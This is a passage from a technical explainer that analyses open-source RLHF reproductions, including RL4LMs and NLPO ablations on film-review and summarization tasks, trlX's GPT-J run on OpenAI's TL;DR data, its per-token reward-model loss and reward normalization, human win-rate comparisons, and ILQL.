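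### What the ablations say about OpenAI's recipe

Removing the KL penalty had the largest effect of any change. Sentiment rose to 0.84 and perplexity to 42, and the model learned to praise films regardless of the prompt. The unpenalized PPO model continued a prompt about a thriller in which a wife disappears with praise for a Christmas film, "a wonderful family movie with a wonderful soundtrack and wonderful characters". After a sober review of Ingmar Bergman's *Shame*, it wrote "I highly recommend these movies!" three times in 48 tokens. Across the validation set, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.29 to 0.20.

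Workers rated the unpenalized PPO texts 0.78 points higher for sentiment than the penalized ones, but 0.30 points lower for coherence. These ratings support OpenAI's concern about policies collapsing onto a few phrasings. They cannot confirm OpenAI's finding that people come to like heavily optimized text less, because nobody asked the workers which text they preferred overall.

The discount results are less favorable to OpenAI's choice of γ = 1. With that setting, PPO's sentiment score was 0.651 and its perplexity 41.0. Lowering γ to 0.95 reduced sentiment to 0.605 and perplexity to 33.5. Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that discounting helps to keep the language natural, at least on this task. But a lower γ also gives the KL penalty more weight relative to the reward, because each token incurs its own penalty in full and receives only a fraction of the final score. A discounted run therefore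 resembles one with a higher β. The team did not compare the two settings at equal KL, which would have separated these effects. With γ at 0.5, sentiment was 0.511, barely above the untrained model's score.

Another ablation varied the amount of data used to train the reward classifier. PPO scored 0.598 with a classifier trained on 2,000 labeled reviews, almost the same as the 0.605 it scored with 20,000. SFT on 10,000 positive reviews scored only 0.539. Ziegler and colleagues had also gained almost nothing from extra sentiment labels. But sentiment is easy to learn, so neither result is much evidence about summarization.

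CommonGen shows why it helps to run SFT first. Plain T5 is poor at this task, so without SFT the KL penalty holds the policy close to a poor model. Policies trained this way learned to repeat the words in the prompt, which earns a high overlap score. Subtracting a point for copied phrases didn't fix the problem, but starting from an SFT model did, even without the deduction. OpenAI had made the same change between its two papers.

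The team also found that training often diverged unless they turned off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

### NLPO: PPO with a shorter list of words

Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that the sheer number of possible tokens makes training unstable. Board games and robots offer a learning algorithm far fewer choices per move. NLPO shortens the list in five steps:

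1. It keeps a second copy of the policy, the masking policy.
2. At each token, it ranks the vocabulary by the masking policy's probabilities and keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, usually 0.9.
3. It sets the current policy's probability for every other token to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and samples from them.
4. It computes rewards, KL penalties and advantages for the sampled texts and makes the usual clipped PPO update.
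5. Every μ updates, it replaces the masking policy with a fresh copy of the current one.

With invented probabilities for the word after "this film was", the mask works like this:

| Word | Masking policy | Current policy | Current policy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| fine | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| awful | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| dull | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |

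The first three words have a total probability of 0.92 under the masking policy, so the mask removes the other two, even though the current policy would choose "awful" 15% of the time. When p is 1, the mask removes nothing and NLPO is the same as PPO. The KL penalty compares the current policy with the model before training, while the mask comes from a recent policy that has already learned something about the task.

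In the abstract, the team writes that NLPO "exhibits greater stability and performance" than earlier methods such as PPO. If stability means that different seeds give similar results, the main film-review scores mostly fail to support the first half of that claim:

| Start | KL target | PPO sentiment | NLPO sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.546 ± 0.022 | 0.564 ± 0.043 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.594 ± 0.022 | 0.582 ± 0.037 |
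| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 0.611 ± 0.023 |
| GPT-2 | No penalty | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 0.858 ± 0.029 |
| SFT | 0.1 | 0.626 ± 0.014 | 0.620 ± 0.014 |
| SFT | No penalty | 0.796 ± 0.004 | 0.777 ± 0.042 |

When training starts from plain GPT-2, NLPO's results vary almost twice as much as PPO's at all three KL targets. Without a KL penalty, NLPO varies less than PPO from plain GPT-2 but more from SFT. With five seeds, a twofold difference in spread can easily arise by chance, so the table doesn't show that NLPO is less stable either.

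The evidence that NLPO performs better is a little stronger. The best combination the team tried for NLPO's two extra settings (p at 0.9, μ at 20) scored 0.637 ± 0.013, compared with 0.605 ± 0.023 for PPO in the same set of experiments. NLPO also scored higher and varied less when the team trained the reward classifier on 10,000 reviews (0.617 ± 0.021 against 0.593 ± 0.026) or 2,000, though the averages with 2,000 were almost identical. But NLPO had two more settings to tune, and the scores come from the validation reviews.

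With the KL penalty, human raters saw no difference between NLPO's and PPO's film reviews (p = 0.9 for both sentiment and coherence). On CommonGen without SFT, they rated NLPO's sentences 2.00 for coherence and PPO's 2.84. Asked to use the words "apron", "cut", "hat", "kitchen" and "sausage", the NLPO model wrote "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat". Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that a mask built from a poor policy removes the words a good sentence needs.

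The team reports that raters significantly preferred NLPO to PPO on several tasks when both methods were applied after SFT, but the supporting statistics contain an error. For news summaries, a quality gap of 0.013 points between the two methods has a p-value of 0.009, while a gap of 0.207 between two other models has a p-value of 0.508. Each model had 150 ratings, and in the Tukey test the team used, a larger gap between groups of equal size always has a smaller p-value, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. NLPO's raw averages are slightly higher than PPO's.

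### News summaries trained on word overlap

For CNN/Daily Mail, the team trained T5-base, with 220 million parameters, to write summaries of 50 to 100 tokens. The reward was ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words), an average of several ROUGE scores, or METEOR, which also counts synonyms as matches. AllenAI uses the ROUGE-1 version as the library's quick-start example. Runs that started from plain T5 took 512,000 steps, equivalent to between 5,000 and 10,000 summaries. Runs that started from the SFT model were half as long.

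The test scores below are for the models trained with METEOR as the reward. The consistency score comes from a program that estimates whether the article supports the summary.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 0.401 | 0.175 | 0.333 | 0.993 |
| T5, untrained on this task | 0.372 | 0.145 | 0.256 | 0.654 |
| SFT | 0.411 | 0.177 | 0.309 | 0.654 |
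| PPO | 0.408 | 0.178 | 0.301 | 0.527 |
| NLPO | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.292 | 0.578 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.426 | 0.194 | 0.316 | 0.726 |
| SFT, then NLPO | 0.429 | 0.194 | 0.319 | 0.743 |

Reinforcement learning after SFT raised every score in the table, but the gains are small and the table has no standard deviations. Models trained with ROUGE-1 as the reward scored lower on ROUGE-1 than those trained with METEOR (0.417 against 0.426 for PPO after SFT). The ROUGE-1 models' summaries were also about a quarter shorter, so they had less room to include words from the reference.

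Higher overlap did not produce summaries that people rated higher. Workers gave the SFT model 3.99 for quality, SFT with PPO 3.97, SFT with NLPO 3.98, and the human-written summaries only 3.77. As with OpenAI's hired labelers in 2019, the working conditions may partly explain these ratings. The workers did not have to read the article, and the page hid the rating sliders for only the first 15 seconds.

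A model can raise its consistency score by copying more from the article, a weakness that recalls the smart copiers of 2019. Copying the first three sentences gets a nearly perfect 0.993. In one of the published samples, about Manchester City's transfer budget, the NLPO model's summary is the article's opening sentence, split in two and with one player's name left out. The team did not report how often this happened.

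OpenAI's ROUGE figures show that the measure has little to do with the company's result. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model scored 0.425 on ROUGE-1 for the same news dataset, and RL4LMs reached that score with a model one thirtieth the size. OpenAI's PPO training slightly lowered ROUGE on Reddit posts, whereas RL4LMs uses ROUGE as a reward.

### The one experiment with human comparisons

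Ramamurthy and colleagues did run OpenAI's full procedure once, on CommonGen. For each of 417 pairs of sentences, one from the SFT model and one from SFT with NLPO, three workers chose the better sentence. The researchers then trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 to predict the majority's choice. On held-out pairs, it ranked the preferred sentence above the rejected one about 70% of the time. The new reward added the predicted preference to the METEOR score, and gave the preference less weight when the sentence left out required words.

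Workers preferred sentences from the model trained on this reward in 682 comparisons and sentences from a model trained only on METEOR in 587, or 54% to 46%. The difference is statistically significant and shows that the library can train on a learned reward. The effect is much smaller than OpenAI's. The learned part of the reward came from about 0.6% as many comparisons as OpenAI released for TL;DR, and METEOR still supplied the other part.

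### After 2022

Other researchers took up the film-review task more readily than they did the library's algorithms. *RRHF* (2023), which proposes training on ranked responses instead of using PPO, reused the SFT model and the classifier. It compared its results with the published PPO and NLPO scores and reported doing better than both. *PITA* (2025) still follows the task's design, with 60-token prompts and 5,000 test reviews, and reports KL alongside sentiment.

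Development of RL4LMs has stopped. Its last dated update note is from November 23, 2022. According to pt-edge, which tracks open-source projects, the most recent code push as of April 2026 was on March 1, 2024, though AllenAI has not formally archived the repository. That same day, a user opened a pull request to make RL4LMs work with newer versions of stable-baselines3 and other libraries, which was still open months later. Ecosyste.ms, another tracking service, counted 53 open issues in 2025. Anyone who wants to rerun the GRUE experiments today will probably have to install software from 2022 or update the code themselves.

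## trlX's first TL;DR run with GPT-J

CarperAI ran OpenAI's full procedure on TL;DR, using OpenAI's posts and comparisons and a model nearly as large as OpenAI's best model. It published the run in December 2022 and January 2023 as an example for trlX. The RL4LMs team had tried the full procedure only once, on a few hundred pairs of short sentences.

### A library for larger models

CarperAI wanted to release an open model that follows instructions. OpenAI had shown how to train one with human feedback, but outsiders could use such models only through a company's interface, if at all. A week after releasing trlX, CarperAI announced a coalition to build the open model. EleutherAI and a startup called Multi would train it, Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the trained model. In the announcement, CarperAI described trlX as the first public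 implementation of RLHF that can train models with billions of parameters.

Von Werra had written TRL for GPT-2 and a single graphics processor. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) explain in *trlX* that larger models quickly run out of memory because PPO needs the policy, the reference model and usually a reward model of similar size. At two bytes per parameter, three copies of the smallest GPT-2 take up about 0.7 gigabytes, while three copies of GPT-J, EleutherAI's open model with six billion parameters, take up 36 gigabytes. Training needs a good deal more memory.

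trlX spreads this load over several processors. It also lets users generate text in larger batches than they use for PPO updates. Havrilla and colleagues found that generating the texts can take up to ten times as long as the forward and backward pass of an update. In von Werra's film-review run the updates had been the slower part, but TRL was then updating a small model after every single review.

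trlX keeps TRL's basic idea of letting users plug in any reward. CarperAI's repository page, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, shows a complete PPO program in one line, with a reward that counts how often "cats" appears in a text. Users can instead supply texts that already have rewards and train with Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), which generates no new text during training. CarperAI thanks von Werra there for TRL, which "initially inspired this repo".

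Tasks such as counting cats or praising films don't need a model with six billion parameters, and they don't involve human comparisons. CarperAI needed public preference data for a realistic test. OpenAI had released its TL;DR comparisons but not the 6.7-billion-parameter models it trained on them. A successful run with GPT-J would therefore have given outsiders a model similar to those OpenAI hadn't released.

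### The data

Two online Weights & Biases reports describe the run. *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, from late December 2022, is a short account with code and charts. *Implementing RLHF*, from January 2023, is a longer tutorial whose stated goal is to recreate the results of OpenAI's paper.

Both use OpenAI's filtered Reddit posts, with 116,722 for training, 6,447 for validation (the "dev" set) and 6,553 for testing. The training and validation sets total 123,169 posts, the figure in OpenAI's paper, so CarperAI had the same posts for SFT as OpenAI. The input is the post with its title and subreddit name, and the target is the poster's own summary.

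The reward model's data has 92,858 comparisons for training and 83,797 for validation. These also come from OpenAI's release, although *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives a total of only 64,832, and neither trlX report explains the difference. Each comparison has a post, two summaries, the labeler's choice and sometimes the labeler's notes. In one example, a man asks whether to admit that he has been looking through his girlfriend's phone. The labeler preferred the poster's own summary to a supervised model's, which ended by asking whether the snooping was worth it. "Worth it in what sense?" the labeler wrote. The reward model learns only from the choice, so notes like this don't affect training.

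### Three stages on GPT-J

In the first stage, CarperAI fine-tuned GPT-J on the training posts and their human summaries. It kept the checkpoint with the highest average ROUGE on the validation set. OpenAI had found that ROUGE is a weak guide to what people prefer, but at this stage the model is supposed to imitate human summaries, so word overlap is a reasonable criterion.

The second stage trains a reward model from a copy of this SFT model. The code drops a pair if the two summaries are identical or either has fewer than five words.

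In the third stage, PPO trains the policy, which also starts as a copy of the SFT model. All but eight of its layers are frozen to save memory. According to the January report, the value function starts from the SFT model too. OpenAI had started its value function from the reward model, which was already trained to score summaries. trlX's value function has to learn to predict scores during PPO, so its early estimates are likely to be worse.

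| | OpenAI's largest run | trlX's GPT-J run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 6.7B | 6B |
| Posts for SFT | About 117,000 | 116,722 |
| Comparisons | 64,832 by the paper's count | 92,858 |
| Value function starts from | Reward model | SFT model |
| Posts for PPO | 287,790 | 6,447 in the December report |
| Judge of the summaries | Hired labelers | The reward model, ROUGE and the reader |

Both trlX reports chart the reward model's accuracy but don't state the number in the text. An exact number would still be hard to compare with OpenAI's, because the January code tests on the first 10,000 of more than 83,000 validation pairs rather than a random sample. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on OpenAI's validation data varies widely between batches of labels, so the result may depend heavily on which batches come first in the file. Their 6.9B model reached 68.9% on the full set, which is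 probably the best available guide to what a model of GPT-J's size should achieve.

OpenAI had also tested what its reward models responded to, and the trlX reports describe no such tests. When labelers made small edits that improved a summary, OpenAI's 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. When somebody swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary, the model scored the correct original higher 97.2% of the time. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias toward long summaries is relevant to trlX because its training code treats short and long summaries differently.

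### A loss at every word

OpenAI's loss compares two numbers, one for each summary. trlX's code produces a score at every token and compares the two summaries position by position:

1. It finds the first position at which the two texts differ. Both texts begin with the same post, so this is always somewhere in the summaries.
2. It finds where each summary ends and the padding begins. (Padding is filler that brings all the texts in a batch to the same length.)
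3. It takes the stretch from the first difference to the end of the longer summary.
4. At each position in that stretch it subtracts the rejected summary's score from the chosen summary's score and computes −log σ of the difference.
5. It averages these losses over the stretch.

The model returns the score at the last position of the stretch. The loss skips the post, but the model still receives it as input, so every score in the summary can depend on it.

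As a toy example, suppose somebody is upset about a sister's wedding plans, and people chose the summary "Should I skip her wedding" over "Should I tell my sister about it". Each word counts as one token, and the scores are invented. The summaries share their first two words, so the loss starts at the third.

| Position | Chosen | Score | Rejected | Score | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
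| 3 | skip | 0.2 | tell | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | her | 0.5 | my | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | wedding | 1.5 | sister | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 6 | (padding) | 0.4 | about | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| 7 | (padding) | 0.1 | it | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.91 |

trlX's loss for this pair is the average of the last column, 0.66. That is hardly better than the 0.69 of a model that gives both summaries the same score. With OpenAI's formula, and with each summary's score read at its own last word, the difference is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the loss is 0.31. The same model looks almost ignorant by one measure and fairly confident by the other, so nobody should compare a loss curve from trlX with one from a reward model that uses a single score.

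The two padding positions contribute just over half of trlX's total here. They are included because the chosen summary is two words shorter than the rejected one and the stretch runs to the end of the longer summary. The code also takes the chosen summary's score from the second padding position, so it returns 0.1 instead of the 1.5 at "wedding". If the accuracy calculation compared the two summaries at that position, it would count this pair as wrong, because the rejected summary scores 0.5 there. If people had chosen the longer summary, the code would have returned 0.5, the score at that summary's last word.

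The model can judge a summary at a padding position because that position comes after the whole summary, and the loss trains the model to do so. At position 7 both summaries are complete, but at position 5 the loss compares a finished summary with one that has only reached "Should I tell my sister". The loss compares the two summaries' last words with each other only if the summaries have the same length.

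This could matter in PPO, where there is no second summary to determine where the stretch ends, so the natural place to read the score is the summary's last word. But when a summary was the shorter of its pair, training compared the score at its last word with a score partway through the other summary, and compared the two complete summaries in the padding. How much this distorts the rewards depends on how similar the scores at the last word and in the padding are after training, which neither report measures.

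Averaging over positions also gives the model more to learn from in each comparison, perhaps 30 or 40 differences instead of the one in OpenAI's loss. The model learns to predict from an unfinished summary whether people will like it, much as a value function does. But the final position, the only one whose score PPO uses, makes up a small share of the loss. Its share is a fifth in the toy pair and would be a fortieth with a stretch of 40 tokens.

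Another reader of the January report asked about this mismatch and suggested averaging the scores in PPO as well. That would bring the reward closer to what the loss trains. It would also let the first few words of a summary influence its reward as much as the last few, though the reward model scored those first words without the text that followed.

Other people who trained GPT-J reward models used the simpler design. The code in Hugging Face's *gpt-j-reward-model / modeling_rewards.py* reads one score per text, at the first padding or EOS token, and puts the difference between the two texts' scores into OpenAI's formula. The position where it reads a text's score therefore doesn't depend on the other text in the pair. The trlX reports do not compare the quality of the summaries that the two versions produce after PPO.

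### Measuring each summary against the human one

OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores by a constant, so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The December report quotes OpenAI's sentence about this directly under a different formula:

trlX's reward = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

Here y is the policy's summary of the post x, and y_ref is the human summary of the same post. The human summaries still average 0, because each now scores exactly 0. But trlX subtracts a different number for each post, while OpenAI uses the same number for all of them.

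In an example with two posts and invented scores, the human summaries score 3.0 and 0.5, for a mean of 1.75, and the policy's summaries score 3.5 and 1.5.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's summary, raw score | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Human summary, raw score | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Reward with OpenAI's shift | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Reward in trlX | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The summary of post A gets a much higher reward than the summary of post B with OpenAI's shift, but a lower one in trlX, because B's summary outscores the human-written summary of its post by a wider margin.

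A good argument for trlX's choice is that the reward model's loss only compares summaries of the same post. Adding 5 to the score of every summary of post A, and nothing to those of post B, would leave the loss unchanged, so the comparisons contain no information about whether A's summaries are better than B's. The gap between 3.5 and 1.5 may therefore be an accident of training. Subtracting the human summary's score removes any such offset, while shifting every score by the same constant does not.

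It also makes the reward easier to interpret. Since the reward model learns log odds, a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that people prefer the policy's summary to the human one, and a reward of 1.0 to a 73% chance. OpenAI's main result came from the same comparison, but with labelers choosing between the summaries. In trlX the prediction comes from the model that PPO is optimizing against, so it becomes less trustworthy as training continues.

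The choice should not change the best policy PPO could reach. For a given post, that policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each summary by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If every summary of the post loses 3.0 points, every factor shrinks by the same proportion, and the rescaling cancels the change.

The value function can cancel most of the difference during training as well. PPO learns from the advantage, which is roughly the reward minus the value function's prediction. Suppose the policy's summaries usually get raw scores of 3.3 on post A and 1.0 on post B, and ignore the KL penalty. A well-trained value function would predict 1.55 and −0.75 after OpenAI's shift, and 0.3 and 0.5 in trlX. Either way, the advantages are 0.2 for post A and 0.5 for post B, and PPO makes both summaries more likely. Without a value function, OpenAI's shift would make the summary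 of post B less likely because its reward is negative, even though it is better than the policy's usual summaries of that post.

This works only if the value function can tell the posts apart, which it can because the post comes before the summary in its input. But its input doesn't include the human summary. Some Reddit users summarize a thoughtful post with a joke or half a sentence. If that summary scores very badly, every summary the policy writes for the post earns a large reward. The value function can predict this only if something in the post indicates it or the same post has already appeared in training. Otherwise, the reward is too high for good and bad summaries alike, which adds noise to the updates but does not push the policy toward worse summaries.

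The January report explains the subtraction by the high variance of the raw scores. Subtracting removes differences between posts but adds differences between the people who summarized them, so it lowers the variance if posts vary more than human summaries do. It probably helps most at the start of PPO, when the value function has not yet learned what score to expect for each post.

The reward function in the report wastes compute by running the reward model on the human summary as well as the policy's, although the human summary's score never changes and the code could store it. This setup also requires a human summary for every post used in PPO. OpenAI's did not, and it used a much larger pool of posts at this stage.

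Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, observe that if a reward model is trained on comparisons, any transformation that keeps its scores in order also keeps the preference ranking, and they ask which transformation is best to optimize. Subtracting a number for each post, such as the human summary's score, leaves the best policy unchanged. Scaling the scores can change it, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Havrilla and colleagues later divided trlX's rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, without subtracting the mean, and reported that this improved performance. This scaling also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

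The normalization code had at least one mistake. trlX's release notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, show that version 0.4 added the TL;DR example and that the next version, 0.5.0, fixed a typo in the example's reward normalization and a discrepancy in its settings. The notes don't describe either problem, so it is unclear whether they affected the published run. Rerunning the example with version 0.4 may give different results from running it with a later version.

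### The evidence for success

CarperAI offered sample summaries as evidence that the run had worked, along with two measurements. The mean reward rose during PPO, and the ROUGE score fell below the SFT model's, as it had in OpenAI's work.

The rising reward shows that PPO could optimize a learned reward on a model about 50 times the size of TRL's GPT-2, which was worth demonstrating for a new library. But it is weak evidence that the summaries improved, because OpenAI had already seen predicted preference rise while labelers' actual preference fell.

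A short note in the December report weakens this evidence further. CarperAI had used the dev set as prompts for PPO and had picked the final model by its mean reward on the same set. Taking prompts from outside the training set was sensible, since the SFT model had already seen the human summaries of the training posts. But because the policy practiced on the dev set, its mean reward there is a training score and doesn't show how well it does on new posts.

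Picking the best checkpoint on the dev set probably adds very little luck to the result. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 6,447 posts is uncertain by only about 0.025. The larger problem is that this rule favors the checkpoint that scores highest with the reward model, and past a certain point, optimizing for that score makes the summaries worse by human standards. The mean reward on the untouched test posts would show whether the gain carries over to new posts. But it would come from the same reward model, so detecting this kind of overoptimization would take human evaluation, or at least an independent judge.

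The January report does not repeat the note. It describes one collection of TL;DR posts used for both SFT and PPO but does not name the split that supplied the PPO prompts, so its run may have used different prompts.

The ROUGE comparison is cleaner in one respect because the January report measures ROUGE on the test set. The SFT model scored higher than the PPO model, which the report says agrees with OpenAI's result "wrt the trend", though the agreement is only in direction. The report shows its scores in charts and gives no numbers in the text. Havrilla and colleagues also describe SFT as slightly ahead. They refer to a table of scores in their appendix, but the appendix contains no such table.

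Without printed numbers, readers had little to check their own runs against. One commented that they got a ROUGE-1 of about 0.65, much higher than the charts showed, and asked what could be wrong. OpenAI's 6.7B supervised model had reached only 0.425 on news articles, so a scoring mistake seems likely. For example, the reader may have included the post in the scored text.

CarperAI also chose the SFT checkpoint for its high ROUGE and the PPO checkpoint for its high reward, so some gap in ROUGE was to be expected even if PPO hadn't affected word choice. The drop could mean that PPO improved the summaries in ways ROUGE misses, or that it made them worse. The January report correctly argues that ROUGE doesn't capture human preference, so ROUGE scores are equally poor evidence for and against the PPO model.

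The report shows summaries from the SFT and PPO models side by side for readers to judge. CarperAI had no human ratings to report yet, although it later collected some for a larger set of models. The GPT-J run did not test OpenAI's central claim that labelers preferred its models' summaries to the ones people had written.

CarperAI released the trained models, so others could test them. Its Hugging Face page shows that the SFT model was last updated on January 2, 2023, and the PPO model on January 12. The page for the PPO model, *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo*, has no model card, so it doesn't list settings or results. When Havrilla and colleagues later trained reward models for TL;DR, one based on GPT-J performed best, and they used it to provide the reward for all their PPO policies on that task.

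## trlX's human evaluation across four model sizes

CarperAI had published its GPT-J run without asking people which summaries they preferred. In December 2023, Havrilla and colleagues reported a human evaluation of summarization models at four sizes, from 440 million to 20 billion parameters. At each size they trained one model with PPO and another with Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), which learns from existing summaries. They write that trlX's models beat their baselines "at rates comparable to the original works". For summarization, they support this claim with a chart that mixes two different kinds of win rate.

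### One reward model for every size

The three smaller models are from EleutherAI's open Pythia family, and the largest is GPT-NeoX-20B, also from EleutherAI. The team fine-tuned each model on TL;DR, then trained it further with PPO. All the PPO policies used the same GPT-J reward model, which was about 14 times the size of the smallest policy, whereas OpenAI had used reward models the same size as the policies. Larger reward models agree with people more often, so this probably helped trlX's small policies.

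The paper lists 129,772 posts for SFT, which is within 50 of the total for the whole dataset, including the test set. That number is probably the size of the dataset rather than the training set. But the paper doesn't say which posts the team held out, so readers can't confirm that the test posts used for the human evaluation stayed out of training.

| | OpenAI, 2020 | trlX, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies trained with PPO | 1.3B, 6.7B | 440M, 1.4B, 6.9B, 20B |
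| Reward model | Same size as the policy | GPT-J (6B) for all |
| Baseline in the win rate | Summary by the post's author | SFT model of the same size |
| Judges | About 80 trained contractors | Not described |
| Ratings from 1 to 7 | Coverage, accuracy, coherence, overall quality | Coverage, clarity, inconsistency |
| Correction for length | Yes | None reported |

### What the judges preferred

At each model size, annotators chose between two summaries of a test post, comparing PPO with SFT and, separately, ILQL with SFT. The PPO models won more than 70% of the time at 6B and 20B. Havrilla and colleagues also write that both methods achieve "greater than 10% win-rates" at most sizes. They presumably mean a lead of more than 10 percentage points, since a model with a win rate just above 10% would lose most comparisons. The other win rates appear only in a chart, as do the 20B models' ratings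 for coverage, clarity and inconsistency. The appendix lacks the ROUGE table that the text mentions.

The text doesn't give the number of annotators or comparisons, how often annotators agreed, or any margin of error. A win rate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points with 100 comparisons and 2 points with 500. Even 100 comparisons would be enough to show that people preferred the PPO model to its SFT version. But distinguishing a method that wins 70% of the time from one that wins 65% would take about 700 comparisons for each, so the missing sample size matters more for comparing PPO with ILQL.

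The only annotator instructions in the appendix are for a different task, rating a dialogue assistant. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes OpenAI's procedure for summaries. Labelers first wrote down what they took each summary to mean, before seeing the post, because someone who has read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. They then gave their preference on a nine-point scale. In the comparisons behind OpenAI's main win rates, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time.

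A bias shared by the evaluators could explain trlX's result, but careless judging alone would not, since random choices pull a win rate toward 50%. OpenAI's labelers preferred longer summaries, and the trlX paper doesn't check whether length helped its PPO models. A preference for length cannot explain ILQL's wins, because the paper reports that ILQL's summaries were distinctly shorter than those from both PPO and SFT.

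### Two win rates on one chart

The chart of trlX's win rates includes a line for OpenAI's 6.7B model. According to the caption, this line shows wins over human-written summaries, while trlX's results are wins over SFT models, so the two are not directly comparable.

Suppose the PPO model, the SFT model and the human summaries each have a single quality score, and the chance that people prefer one to another depends only on the difference between their scores, as in the reward model's loss. The odds that PPO beats the human summaries are then the odds that PPO beats SFT multiplied by the odds that SFT beats the human summaries. If PPO beats SFT 70% of the time (odds of 7 to 3) and SFT beats the human summaries 30% of the time (odds of 3 to 7), the product is 1, so PPO would only tie with the human summaries.

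| SFT against human summaries (assumed) | PPO against SFT | PPO against human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 70% | 64% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 20% | 70% | 37% |

trlX's result belongs in the middle column and OpenAI's 70% in the right-hand one. With a weak enough SFT model, a policy can match OpenAI's number on the chart and still lose to the human summaries most of the time.

The same arithmetic can convert OpenAI's result into trlX's terms. OpenAI's larger supervised model beat human summaries 43% of the time. If OpenAI's 6.7B supervised model did equally well, its 6.7B PPO model would have beaten that supervised model about 76% of the time. trlX's "greater than 70%" could be close to 76% or several points lower, so the two projects may have achieved similar gains, but the chart isn't enough to establish that.

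Havrilla and colleagues chose the SFT baseline partly to show that RLHF helps even small models, and it suits that purpose. To compare trlX with OpenAI, they could have asked the same annotators to choose between the PPO summaries and the ones the posters wrote, which are already in the dataset. The annotators could also have compared summaries from OpenAI's released 1.3B model with the posters' summaries. OpenAI's labelers preferred the 1.3B PPO model's summaries 61% of the time, so a very different figure would have shown that the two groups had different standards.

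### ILQL: learning without new samples

ILQL learns from a fixed set of texts with rewards attached. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed it in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), mainly for dialogue, where collecting new samples requires a person or a simulator to reply to the model.

ILQL trains two estimates at every token. Q is the reward to expect after choosing a particular next token, and V is the reward to expect from the text so far, assuming good choices from there on. The method works as follows:

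1. For each token in the data, it moves Q toward that token's immediate reward plus V at the next position, multiplied by a discount factor.
2. It moves V toward the higher Q values among the continuations in the data. The loss is |τ − 1(Q < V)| · (Q − V)², where 1(Q < V) equals 1 if Q is below V and 0 otherwise, and τ lies between 0.5 and 1.
3. It adds a loss that lowers Q for tokens the data doesn't contain at that point, because nothing in the data could correct an estimate that is too high.
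4. To write text, it takes the next-token probabilities from a supervised model, multiplies each by e^(w(Q − V)), and rescales them to add up to 1. The user sets w.

The second step distinguishes ILQL from methods that learn an average. Suppose half the continuations after some phrase have a Q of +1 and half have −1, so their average is 0. With τ at 0.9, the loss weighs the good continuations nine times as heavily as the bad ones, and V settles at 0.8. Snell and colleagues give film reviews as an example. "The movie wasn't" usually begins a bad review but may also begin the best ones. A method that learns averages avoids the phrase, while ILQL can learn that it's worth using if the right words follow.

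For the fourth step, suppose the supervised model gives "tell" a probability of 0.6 and "skip" 0.4, and Q − V is −0.5 for "tell" and +1 for "skip". If w is 1, the probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75. This resembles the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but here the adjustment happens at each token. Users can change w after training, whereas changing β in PPO requires another training run.

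Snell and colleagues tested ILQL only with the smallest GPT-2. In one experiment, the model wrote replies to Reddit comments and a filter gave each reply 0, −5 or −10 depending on how toxic it was. Ordinary supervised training averaged −3.51, supervised training on non-toxic replies −0.74, and ILQL 0.0. They compared ILQL with supervised and other offline methods, but not with PPO. They warn that ILQL may not work when the data is very poor for the task.

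The trlX experiment therefore applied ILQL to a model about 160 times larger and compared it with PPO. The team rewarded summaries with +1 or −1 instead of reward model scores and found this worked better. For their dialogue experiments, where the preferred response got +1 and the rejected one −1, they explain that the reward model sometimes ranks the rejected response higher, which adds errors to the training data. Using these labels also removes the need for a reward model. ILQL could also start from the base model, since starting from the SFT model brought little benefit.

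ILQL did slightly worse than PPO on TL;DR, and Havrilla and colleagues conclude that offline methods still perform worse than PPO. However, the evaluation compared each method's summaries only with the SFT model's, not with each other, and the text does not give ILQL's exact win rates.

The paper says ILQL takes "a fraction" of PPO's compute but gives no number for TL;DR, though its dialogue experiments allow a rough estimate. With a 6.9B model, ILQL reached its best reward after 286 minutes on 16 GPUs, or 76 GPU-hours. PPO ran for 9,000 steps with batches of 128. At the speed the paper reports for PPO with another model of about this size, that would take about 780 GPU-hours, or about 200 if the step count includes each of PPO's four passes over a batch. ILQL would then have used somewhere between a third and a tenth of PPO's compute. Because the models and settings differ, the estimate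 is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

### Sharing frozen layers

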